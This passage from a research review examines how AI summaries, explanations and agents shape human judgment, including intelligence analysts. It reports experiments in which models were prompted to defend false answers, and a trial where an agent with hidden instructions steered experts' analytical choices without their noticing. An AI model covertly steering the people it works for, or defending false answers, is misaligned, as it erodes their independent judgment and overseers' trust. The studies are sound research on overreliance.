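In the second experiment, analysts turned 75 of the model's drafts into finished summaries and wrote another 67 summaries without a draft. They reported correcting factual errors at least "a little" in 44 of the 75 drafts, or 59 percent. Kramer and colleagues also measured the edits, which changed a median of 27 percent of the draft. That figure includes additions, so it is not directly comparable with the 2.3 percent of text that SmartBook's senior analyst deleted.

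Analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 seconds to write a summary from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant said the drafts worked well when the facts were right, but checking and correcting invented facts took longer than starting again. The analysts had to learn about each incident first, whereas someone who had just investigated it might spot errors faster.

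### Whether analysts prefer accurate summaries

Kramer and colleagues then asked two other analysts to compare the 75 jointly written summaries with the original human ones. The two analysts preferred the joint summary in 116 of 150 judgments (77 percent) and the human one in 17 (11 percent), and rated them equally good in the other 17. This is good evidence that readers liked the joint summaries, but weaker evidence that those summaries contained fewer errors.

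The comparison may have favoured the joint summaries for reasons unrelated to the model. Analysts had written the original summaries in 2022 and 2023 as part of their ordinary work, and some read like rough notes. They wrote the joint summaries as paid participants in a study, with instructions to make them complete, correct and concise. Comparing the joint summaries with the 67 that participants wrote from scratch would have been fairer, because the same people wrote both sets under the same conditions.

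Length could also have helped, since the median joint summary had 345 characters, compared with 264 for the median original. But length alone was not enough, because analysts usually preferred the shorter human summaries to the unedited model summaries, which were about as long as the joint ones at 349 characters. The editing must have improved something that the two judges could see, and it probably removed a fair number of errors.

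The first experiment hints at what analysts respond to. The percentages below are shares of the comparisons for each type of incident. Coin mining means using a hijacked computer to produce cryptocurrency.

| Incident | Preferred the human summary | Noted missing details in the model's summary | Noted factual errors in the model's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 23% | 51% |
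| Exposed credentials | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Coin mining | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |

Analysts noted factual errors about equally often for malware and coin mining, but they preferred the human summary far more often for malware, probably because the model's malware summaries left out much more. Cloud intrusions had the most factual errors, but the preference for human summaries was weaker there than for malware. There were only about 42 comparisons of each type, so this pattern could be partly due to chance. Still, it suggests that analysts' preferences depend at least as much on completeness as on accuracy, even though the more complete summary can be the less accurate one.

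The analysts who edited the drafts were less enthusiastic than the two judges. Of the 13 who completed a survey, five thought working with the model produced better summaries, five thought writing from scratch did, and three saw no difference. One analyst valued the consistent structure but worried about the consequences of an invented fact.

To calculate a wrong-acceptance rate, someone would have to check each finished summary against the incident record and count how many of the model's false statements the editors left in. A reader can like a summary that still contains a false statement, particularly if the summary is clear and looks complete.

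### How slant changes decisions

Summaries can also mislead through their tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* that models changed the sentiment of the text they were given in about 22 percent of cases. UC San Diego's press release *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, which covers a later version of the work, gives 26.5 percent for summaries of product reviews. This happened partly because models left out qualifications that came later in a review. The models were mostly small, and the only commercial one was the old GPT-3.5 Turbo.

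To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers had 70 people read either reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or an increase of about 60 percent, though the press release describes it as a 32 percent increase.

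The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became positive in the summary, so the 32 points are not the effect of a typical summary. Overall, 26.5 percent of summaries changed the original sentiment. If all of those changes were as extreme as the chosen examples, and the other summaries had no effect, the average effect across all summaries would be between 8 and 9 points. The real average was probably lower, since most changes would have been milder.

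Unlike intelligence analysts, the shoppers were making hypothetical purchases, with no training in weighing sources and no supervisor to question their conclusions. An analyst has to consider other explanations and state a probability, which leaves more room for doubt than a decision to buy a radio. Alessa suggested the effect could be more extreme when the stakes are high, but the experiment did not test this, and higher stakes could also make people more careful.

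The shoppers who read summaries were like an analyst who reads only a summary in one important way. They did not see the reviews, so they could not have known that the tone had changed. Training might make an analyst more suspicious of summaries in general, but it could not supply the sources the analyst had not read.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied how people judge products when they see both an AI summary and customer reviews. They asked 278 US participants to consider buying four products for a friend. For each product, participants read the description, then an Amazon-style AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers made half of the summaries conflict with the reviews by reversing every judgment, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use".

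The reading order made a large difference. The coefficients in the researchers' statistical model imply that a negative summary lowered ratings by about 1.5 points when people read it before the reviews, but by only about 0.6 points when they read it afterwards. A positive summary raised ratings by about 0.3 points when read first and 0.2 points when read afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence in either order, and people followed them more than the summary when the two conflicted.

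Reading the source afterwards can therefore undo at least some of the effect of a misleading summary. But participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. They consistently said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had changed their ratings more. People who do not realise that a summary has influenced them have less reason to check it.

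Checking was also easy in this experiment because the four reviews were short and either all positive or all negative, so a conflict with the summary was hard to miss. An analyst would have to read many more of the forty reports to discover that a summary had given too little weight to the two about an exercise.

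## Do source extracts and explanations help readers catch wrong answers?

An analyst who doubts a sentence in a summary could reread all forty reports, but few have the time. Many tools therefore show source extracts beside the answer or have a model explain why the answer is right. The analyst still has to compare an extract with the answer, but can accept the model's comparison when given an explanation.

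### An experiment with three kinds of support

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared source extracts and explanations with the full source. They recruited 162 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and randomly assigned 54 to each of three groups. Every participant judged 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered the location of each study, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

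On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 20B, write plausible false answers, then edited them to match the true ones in format and detail. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the true location was Scotland and the false one was Alberta, Canada.

Only one group could open and search the full article. A second group instead saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, according to a standard search method called BM25. The third saw an explanation written by GPT-OSS 20B.

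| Average | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgment (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that produced the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting material (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
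| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

The differences in overall accuracy and confidence were not statistically significant, and people with explanations took little more than half the time. The acceptance figures are more worrying, because only about 70 of every 100 answers were true. People who accepted 86.5 of every 100 must therefore have accepted at least 16.5 of the 30 or so false ones, or about 55 percent.

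### Calculating the wrong-acceptance rate

We can estimate the wrong-acceptance rate, as well as its minimum, from the acceptance rate and the overall accuracy. Let A be the share of all answers that people accept, C their overall accuracy, and w the share of answers that are wrong. Let a be the share of true answers they accept, and b the share of wrong answers they accept (the wrong-acceptance rate).

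The accepted answers are a mixture of true and wrong ones:

A = (1 − w)a + wb

People judge correctly when they accept a true answer or reject a wrong one:

C = (1 − w)a + w(1 − b)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the true answers:

A − C = w(2b − 1)

Rearranging gives:

b = ½[1 + (A − C)/w]

For the explanation group, A − C is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, which gives (1 + 0.057/0.30) / 2, or about 0.60. Adding the first two equations gives the acceptance rate for true answers, a = (A + C − w) / [2(1 − w)].

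| Calculated rate | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| True answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

These percentages are approximate calculations from the published averages, and Irons and colleagues do not report them. If the share of wrong answers were actually 27 or 33 percent, the wrong-acceptance rates would change by less than four percentage points.

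The calculated figures agree with the researchers' own analysis of accuracy on wrong answers, in which people with passages did best and people with explanations did worst. In that analysis, the explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.78 below the passage group. The corresponding calculated gaps are 33 and 40 percentage points. The two sets of gaps are consistent if individual scores had standard deviations of roughly 20 to 31 points, which is plausible when each person judged only four or five wrong answers.

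### Why overall accuracy barely differed

Compared with people who had the full article, people with explanations made many more mistakes on wrong answers but fewer on true ones. True answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one. Out of 100 answers, people with explanations would accept about ten more wrong ones and reject about five fewer true ones, so their overall accuracy would be only about five points lower.

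The comparison depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If only 10 of the 100 answers were wrong and people accepted true and wrong answers at the same rates as before, overall accuracy would be 92 percent with explanations, 89 percent with the full article and 84 percent with passages. Explanations would seem to be the best support, although people using them would still accept 60 percent of the wrong answers. As models make fewer mistakes, tests that measure only overall accuracy will tend to favour whichever tool makes people least critical.

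People who used passages also rejected more true answers, about 16 percent compared with 9 percent for people who used the full article. Rejecting a true answer is probably better than telling a minister something false, but it is still not appropriate reliance. The analyst may lose useful information or spend time checking it again.

### Simple and synthesised answers

Irons and colleagues also separated simple answers, such as a location, from synthesised ones (lists or summaries). The kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers. On synthesised answers, people given explanations were significantly less accurate than people given the full article, and they accepted far more answers than either of the other groups.

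A single sentence can be enough to check where a study took place, but the capercaillie article's main finding was harder to check because it had several parts. Giving predators other food had cut nest predation from 53 to 22 percent and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130 percent. In the false version, breeding success rose 35 percent and predator sightings fell 70 percent. Someone with the article had to find the right results and compare each number, while someone with an explanation could avoid that work by accepting the explanation. Irons and colleagues suggest that people did avoid the work, but they did not test this directly.

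People with passages tended to make the opposite mistake on synthesised answers, accepting fewer of them than people with the full article. Three paragraphs may not contain every item in a true list, and readers who cannot find one item may reject the whole answer. This analysis was exploratory, but the finding matters for intelligence work because most of what analysts want from a summary is synthesised.

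### Why the explanations misled people

Irons and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that the explanations recommended a decision, while the passages only gathered information. They argue that a recommendation can leave people complacent and less familiar with the material they are judging.

The trust ratings are consistent with this. Participants who saw explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the article or the passages, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more. People who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57). It is unclear which came first, because participants rated their trust at the end, and those who had accepted nearly every answer may have concluded that the AI was accurate.

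The researchers prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was false. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so believing the explanation was more reasonable than the 60 percent figure might suggest. A model asked neutrally whether the article supported the answer might have caught many of the errors.

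The model sometimes objected to a false answer despite the prompt, and the researchers kept those explanations. If the objections warned some readers, people who saw the model defend a false answer probably accepted it more than 60 percent of the time.

People with explanations also had no article to check, so only some of their errors clearly count as automation bias.

The participants were members of the public reading science news and had little reason to care about the answers, so professionals might be more careful. However, the researchers excluded articles for which participants had opened too little of the supporting material. This made sense for comparing the three kinds of support, but it removed judgments made without checking, and people who don't check might accept even more errors in ordinary use.

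### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool others. Sixteen workers had no help, and the rest saw either Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, both, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim. The model was GPT-3.5, now very old, and its explanations reached the right verdict for 78 percent of the claims.

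Overall, people judged 73 percent of claims correctly with passages and 74 percent with an explanation, compared with 59 percent without help. They took about two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with an explanation. The table divides the claims by whether the verdict in ChatGPT's single explanation was right.

| Help given | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
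|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

At 35 percent accuracy, people agreed with 65 percent of the wrong explanations. But people without help also misjudged 51 percent of these claims, so the explanations account for about 14 of the 65 points. Irons and colleagues had no group that saw only the answers, so nobody can make the same correction to their result.

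The last row of the table is closest to the situation of an analyst who has both the sources and an explanation. When the explanation was wrong, people who had both the passages and the explanation were less accurate than people who had only the passages, although they spent slightly longer on each claim. The groups were small, so this difference is uncertain, but it is some evidence that an explanation can mislead people who have the source in front of them.

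When people who saw only an explanation caught an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to notice.

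Showing people arguments for both sides protected them from wrong explanations but removed much of the benefit of right ones. People also had to judge which side was more convincing, and ChatGPT could invent a fact to support the wrong side. Explanations written to deceive are a separate problem, because their author is trying to make the false side convincing.

### Newer experiments

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links to sources separately and together. They gave 308 US adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with a model's answer. When the model was wrong, people accepted its answer 78 percent of the time with neither an explanation nor links, 83 percent with an explanation, 68 percent with links and 77 percent with both. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of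 their benefit.

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The five-point increase from adding an explanation to a bare answer is more useful. It is much smaller than the 33-point gap between the full article and the explanation at CSIRO. The tasks were very different, and acceptance in the study by Kim and colleagues was already so high that it could rise little further. But the contrast suggests that much of the harm at CSIRO may have come from taking the article away.

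*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test at Google DeepMind. Paid raters checked sentences that Google's Gemini models had written for users, with help from different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdicts were right only about 60 percent of the time.

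Some raters saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations but not its verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, they were 79.3 percent accurate, compared with 71.3 percent for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were 64.0 percent accurate, compared with 61.5 percent for unaided raters, so the quotations did no measurable harm. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were 84 to 86 percent accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

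This supports the CSIRO result with more realistic errors, since the false sentences came from ordinary use and nobody had asked the fact-checker to defend a wrong answer. Jain and colleagues point out that the fact-checker may have found good quotations but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Readers might do worse if the quotations themselves were misleading.

In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered it. By then, unaided raters had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent accuracy on the full set of sentences. Experienced analysts may also gain less from such help than novices do, although practice at a rating task is not the same as a career in intelligence.

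Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a more reassuring result in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to judge eight claims with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Participants used wrong verdicts 36 percent of the time without an explanation and 32 to 39 percent with one, depending on its type, but the differences were not significant.

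Easy access to evidence may have protected these readers, but two other features of the experiment could also have helped. Participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any, and they used even correct verdicts only 73 percent of the time. Everyone also saw a verdict and a certainty score, a combination that Jain and colleagues found was enough to make people rely too much on the AI. The group without explanations may therefore already have been relying on it too much. The experiment is good evidence that adding an explanation need not increase overreliance, but weaker evidence that showing a verdict is harmless.

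### How often readers open the sources

A source can expose an error only if somebody reads it, and people rarely open cited sources in ordinary web searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) examined browsing records from 900 US adults for March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary above the search results, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1 percent of visits. The researchers counted only the first three citations, so the true figure may be slightly higher. Many searches are also about things nobody needs to verify, which may partly explain the low rate.

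People click on sources more when their task is to judge accuracy, but still not very often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of only about 12 percent. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened at least one source in about 26 percent of the cases where they had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time.

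Participants answered correctly in 60 percent of the cases where they clicked a source link and 49 percent of those where they did not. Careful people may both click more and answer better, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. Links can also affect people who don't open them. Some participants said an answer seemed more credible because it had links, which is a poor reason to believe it if nobody has checked that the linked pages support it.

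The documents in the experiment by Warren and colleagues were much easier to reach, and people used them far more. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. This is encouraging for agencies, which can put the source text inside the analyst's tool. But a written explanation seems to reduce checking even when checking takes one click. Only 55 to 57 percent of the people who saw an explanation opened every document, compared with 83 percent of those who did not see one.

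None of these participants were analysts. Analysts have to cite sources in their own reports, so they have more reason to open a summary's sources. Harrison and colleagues tested cited summaries with five analysts using SumSifter, an early version of their SummShaper prototype. SumSifter showed the summary beside its source. When an analyst clicked a citation, the tool scrolled the source to the cited line and drew a link between the two passages.

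Each analyst received five summaries, and the researchers had added two false sentences to each of three summaries. If all five analysts read every summary, they had 30 chances to catch a false sentence. Harrison and colleagues write that the analysts identified the false sentences "in many instances", but give no number. The software recorded what the analysts did on screen, but the published results do not include how often they opened a citation, so it is unknown whether they found the errors by checking or because something sounded wrong. One false sentence was about a summer research programme that would build an AI able to predict geopolitical events with 90 percent accuracy, which an analyst could easily doubt without opening a citation.

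The analysts' comments show why citations can be slow to use. One liked being able to compare a sentence with its source but found the links made the summary harder to read. Another said checking took longer when a sentence had several sources, because it was hard to tell which source supported which part.

This problem grows with the number of documents. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from the US Department of Defense, tested whether a better arrangement of the sources would help. Some participants saw the documents in a list and others saw them laid out as a map, with the same links between claims and evidence. The maps improved overall accuracy and reduced workload, most clearly when people had to work out which documents were relevant.

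One of the maps groups documents by subject and places each summary sentence near the documents that support it. A group of documents with no sentence nearby may cover a subject that the summary left out. For the forty reports about the army brigade, the map could show the two reports about a scheduled exercise far from every summary sentence. This would give an analyst a reason to open them, which ordinary citations cannot do.

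## How far do a model's draft judgments replace the analyst's own?

An analyst can check a sentence in a summary against the report it came from, but no single report can confirm a draft judgment such as "the brigade is likely to cross the border within two weeks." That judgment depends on choices the analyst makes, such as whether to compare this month's fuel deliveries with last month's or with those of the same month last year. If the army holds an exercise every autumn, the first comparison may suggest preparations for an attack while the second suggests nothing unusual. Both comparisons are reasonable, and a model that helps with the work may favour one of them.

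### A trial with 50 data analysts

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far professionals let an AI agent make judgment calls for them. Fifty data analysts spent about an hour on a statistical problem with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Anthropic makes Claude Code and employs two of the three authors, and the third belongs to its fellows programme. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the trial was meant to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still decide what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

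The participants were well qualified for the task, though they were not intelligence analysts. All had passed a test on causal inference, the methods for estimating what a policy or event caused. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 65 percent had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience.

Participants worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service, which about 40 percent of them had joined. The board wanted to know whether to expand the service or stop it. It sought a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent but had not said how to measure productivity. Participants therefore had to make four analytical decisions before they could recommend anything. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two main options for each decision and for the recommendation.

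| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Comparison of levels, with adjustment |
| Farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

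A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in results on farms that joined with the change on farms that did not. The other method compares the results themselves and adjusts for other differences between the farms. Each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to put it above or below the board's threshold.

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the instructions, and none guessed.

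Participants chose the option the agent favoured in 86 percent of the analytical decisions. If the agent had no influence, the figure would have been about 50 percent, because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured and would have matched people's own preferences half the time.

People chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, so the agent's lean shifted their choices by 72 percentage points. One interpretation is that the agent determined about 72 of every 100 decisions, and participants would have made the other 28 the same way whatever it favoured. Half of those 28 would match the agent by chance, which brings total agreement to 86.

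### Persuasion and indifference

Many participants may have had no view of their own to give up. In 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position. In 39 percent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Someone with no opinion on a question has little reason to reject a reasonable suggestion, particularly with only an hour for the whole analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

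The switch rate is better evidence of persuasion. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60 percent switched to the agent's side, compared with about 7 percent who switched sides when the agent agreed with them. However, the 60 percent probably comes from few cases. If the agent spoke first in 77 percent of the 200 analytical decisions, participants committed themselves first in at most about 46, and the agent would have disagreed in roughly half of those.

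KIberblick compares the pattern to anchoring, which also happens when a colleague makes the first proposal in a meeting. The trial had no group that received the same arguments from a human colleague, so it does not show whether people defer more to an agent than to a confident co-worker.

### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent's lean had a smaller and less certain effect on the recommendation itself. It raised the chance that participants would recommend the policy the agent favoured by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1 to 35 points. The true effect could therefore be close to nothing or fairly large. Each participant made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions, and could propose a one-year trial instead of choosing a side.

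Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The agent's lean raised the chance of this by 23 points, but this result was even more uncertain (p = 0.110).

The agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the estimate behind it, which depended on four earlier choices, most of which the agent had settled. Knowing only which options the agent favored on those four choices, the researchers could predict 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis was exploratory and covered at most 50 recommendations, so the 82 percent is a rough figure. An agent that steers an analyst towards the measure that shows a 6 percent gain can influence the recommendation without arguing for expansion.

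The same could happen with the army brigade. A supervisor might confirm that "likely to attack" follows from a sharp rise in fuel deliveries. But the doubtful step was comparing the deliveries with last month's, and the finished assessment might not mention that comparison.

### Arguments repeated without mention of the agent

After the task, participants explained their choices in writing. Seventy-seven percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they weren't confused about what they had done.

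This doesn't prove that the participants were hiding the agent's role or had forgotten it. When asked why they used yield per hectare, they could reasonably answer that "operating costs were recorded inconsistently" whether they thought of that themselves or read it on the screen. Some might also have thought of the same argument unaided, but the near-verbatim repetition is hard to explain that way. A reader of these explanations couldn't tell where the reasoning came from.

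Fifty-two percent of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This is weaker evidence that experts did not notice the agent's influence than press coverage suggested, because barely half of participants said it and the agent's direct effect on the recommendation was the least clear of its effects. Participants might have been right that they drew the conclusion themselves, working from an estimate that the agent had shaped.

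Participants who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else, so their stated confidence would not have helped a supervisor identify them. An analyst could also meet ICD 203's requirements on sources and assumptions without disclosing that a model had proposed the method.

### Why this is deference and not error

This trial cannot give a wrong-acceptance rate because it had no wrong answers. Both options in each decision were defensible, so following the agent was not a commission error. The agent's advice also did not contradict clear evidence, so participants could not show the usual sign of automation bias, which is following advice against such evidence. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that research on overreliance normally assumes each decision has a right answer, and that without one there is no way to say how much reliance is appropriate.

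The trial does show that the participants' choices depended heavily on which way their agents leaned, which was decided by a coin toss. Two equally competent analysts could receive the same data and reach opposite recommendations because their agents had leaned different ways. The board would probably have taken either recommendation as the analyst's independent view of the evidence.

The opposite problem arises when everyone's model leans the same way. Suppose two analysts work separately with such agents, and each independently follows the agent on 86 percent of decisions. They would agree on any one decision about 76 percent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), and on all four about 33 percent of the time. Two analysts without agents, whose preferences were evenly split, would agree on all four about 6 percent of the time. Officials could mistake the extra agreement for corroboration.

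This could easily happen in practice, because models lean towards certain options without any instruction. In a check KIberblick describes, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The researchers acknowledge that it might argue for them less persistently than an agent told to take a side, so the 86 percent may not carry over to ordinary use. They also note that they used a single task with synthetic data, and that participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. A little under a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they had results, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

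An intelligence analyst who has followed one army for ten years would more often have an opinion before opening the tool, and the tool might influence them less. A newly assigned analyst would be more like the trial's participants. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence, but a trial with 50 people could miss a moderate difference.

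Expertise may give more protection against an invalid solution, which an expert can recognise, than against a one-sided case for a valid one. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more of the work finished more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the problem into parts and examined what the agent had done.

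The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the cooperative's analysis that had right answers. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6 percent of analyses by people who worked with the agent and 55 percent of analyses by people who worked without it, and the median times were 65 and 90 minutes. But only 11 people worked without the agent, so the 55 percent represents about six people, and because they chose to work without it, they may have differed from the others in other ways. These results are still a reason not to treat the trial as a case against using agents.

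### How suggestions change the labels

Deference can also distort the evidence that organisations use to judge a model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara studied this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), using 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read short extracts from community discussions in New York and Boston and decided which themes applied. The New York themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, concerned health and vaccine decisions. Intelligence analysts do similar work when they sort intercepted messages or social media posts by subject and attitude, and several labels may be plausible there too.

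Five people labelled each extract, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw labels suggested by a language model, shown as text, as text that identified AI as the source, or as options already highlighted on the screen. The models were an early version of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old.

People took many of the suggestions, and the resulting labels moved significantly towards the model's. The three-out-of-five rule offers little protection against this. If two of five people would have chosen "vaccine hesitancy" unaided, only one more person has to accept the suggestion to change the group's decision.

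The suggestions did not save time. On the New York extracts, unaided workers averaged 54 seconds per extract, compared with 66 to 91 seconds for workers with suggestions, who also had to rate them. Workers with suggestions generally felt more confident and thought they understood the community better. They failed about as many basic comprehension checks as unaided workers, so they were apparently still reading attentively when their judgments shifted.

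The task had no definitive answer key, so nobody can say that the shifted labels were worse. But when Schroeder and colleagues used those labels as an answer key, the models' measured performance rose significantly. An intelligence office would have the same problem if it graded a model against assessments that its analysts had written with that model's help. The model's assessments would appear to match those of independent experts, when the experts had partly adopted them.

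### Answers changed from right to wrong

When a task has a right answer, researchers can distinguish useful deference from harmful deference. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether, in medicine, the way a model presents accurate facts can lead people to a worse decision. In intelligence work, a model could write that an attack "cannot be ruled out" or that it is "unlikely." Both might be true, but a reader could respond to them very differently.

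Under their definition, a model's text is rhetorically misaligned when an actual reader's expected payoff after reading it (R) is lower than a perfectly rational reader's (R*). A text can therefore leave readers better off than no text at all and still be misaligned, because they could have made better use of the same information.

In the experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing examination. They gave an answer and their confidence in it, read a model's analysis, and could then change their answer. The table shows how often the model was right and how often people changed their answers in each direction, as shares of all cases for that model.

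| Model | Model's accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |

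The last two models are variants of Llama 3.1 8B with different training. None of the eight is now among the newest models. Averaged across them, people changed a wrong answer to the right one in 17.3 percent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 2.8 percent, or about six helpful changes for every harmful one. In roughly another 7.5 percent, they replaced one wrong answer with another. There were 939 cases across all the models, so a harmful rate of 2 or 3 percent for a single model is only a few answers.

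The harmful rate is low partly because only 45.7 percent of participants' first answers were correct, and only a correct answer could be changed to a wrong one. When the participant was right and the model was wrong, 10.3 percent changed to a wrong answer, which is a more useful measure of automation bias. But when both were right, 5.6 percent still changed to a wrong answer, perhaps because they misread the analysis or lost confidence. The model's error may therefore account for only about 5 of the 10 percentage points.

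Even 10 percent is far below the 60 percent of data analysts who switched sides when the agent disagreed, but the two figures measure different things. A data analyst who switched gave up one defensible option for another, while a medical participant with a right answer might actually have known it. The medical participants also read a fixed text, whereas the data analysts worked with an agent that could answer their objections. Writing down an answer first may also have helped the medical participants stick to it, though the data analysts who switched had taken a side too.

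Cheng and colleagues attribute many of the changed answers to the models' language. One participant abandoned a correct answer about cervical cancer because of the phrase "leading to the disruption of normal cell cycle regulation." Another changed a correct answer about a patient with earwax after the model raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss, although the patient reported hearing well. The most common explanation, in 58.9 percent of the classified cases, was that the AI seemed a reliable or expert source.

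Participants gave these explanations only after the experimenters had revealed the right answer, so those who had abandoned it had a reason to blame the text. The human experiment also did not compare different wordings of the same information, so it cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the content. The counts of changed answers are the stronger result because they do not depend on these explanations.

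### Whether people learn from the model's mistakes

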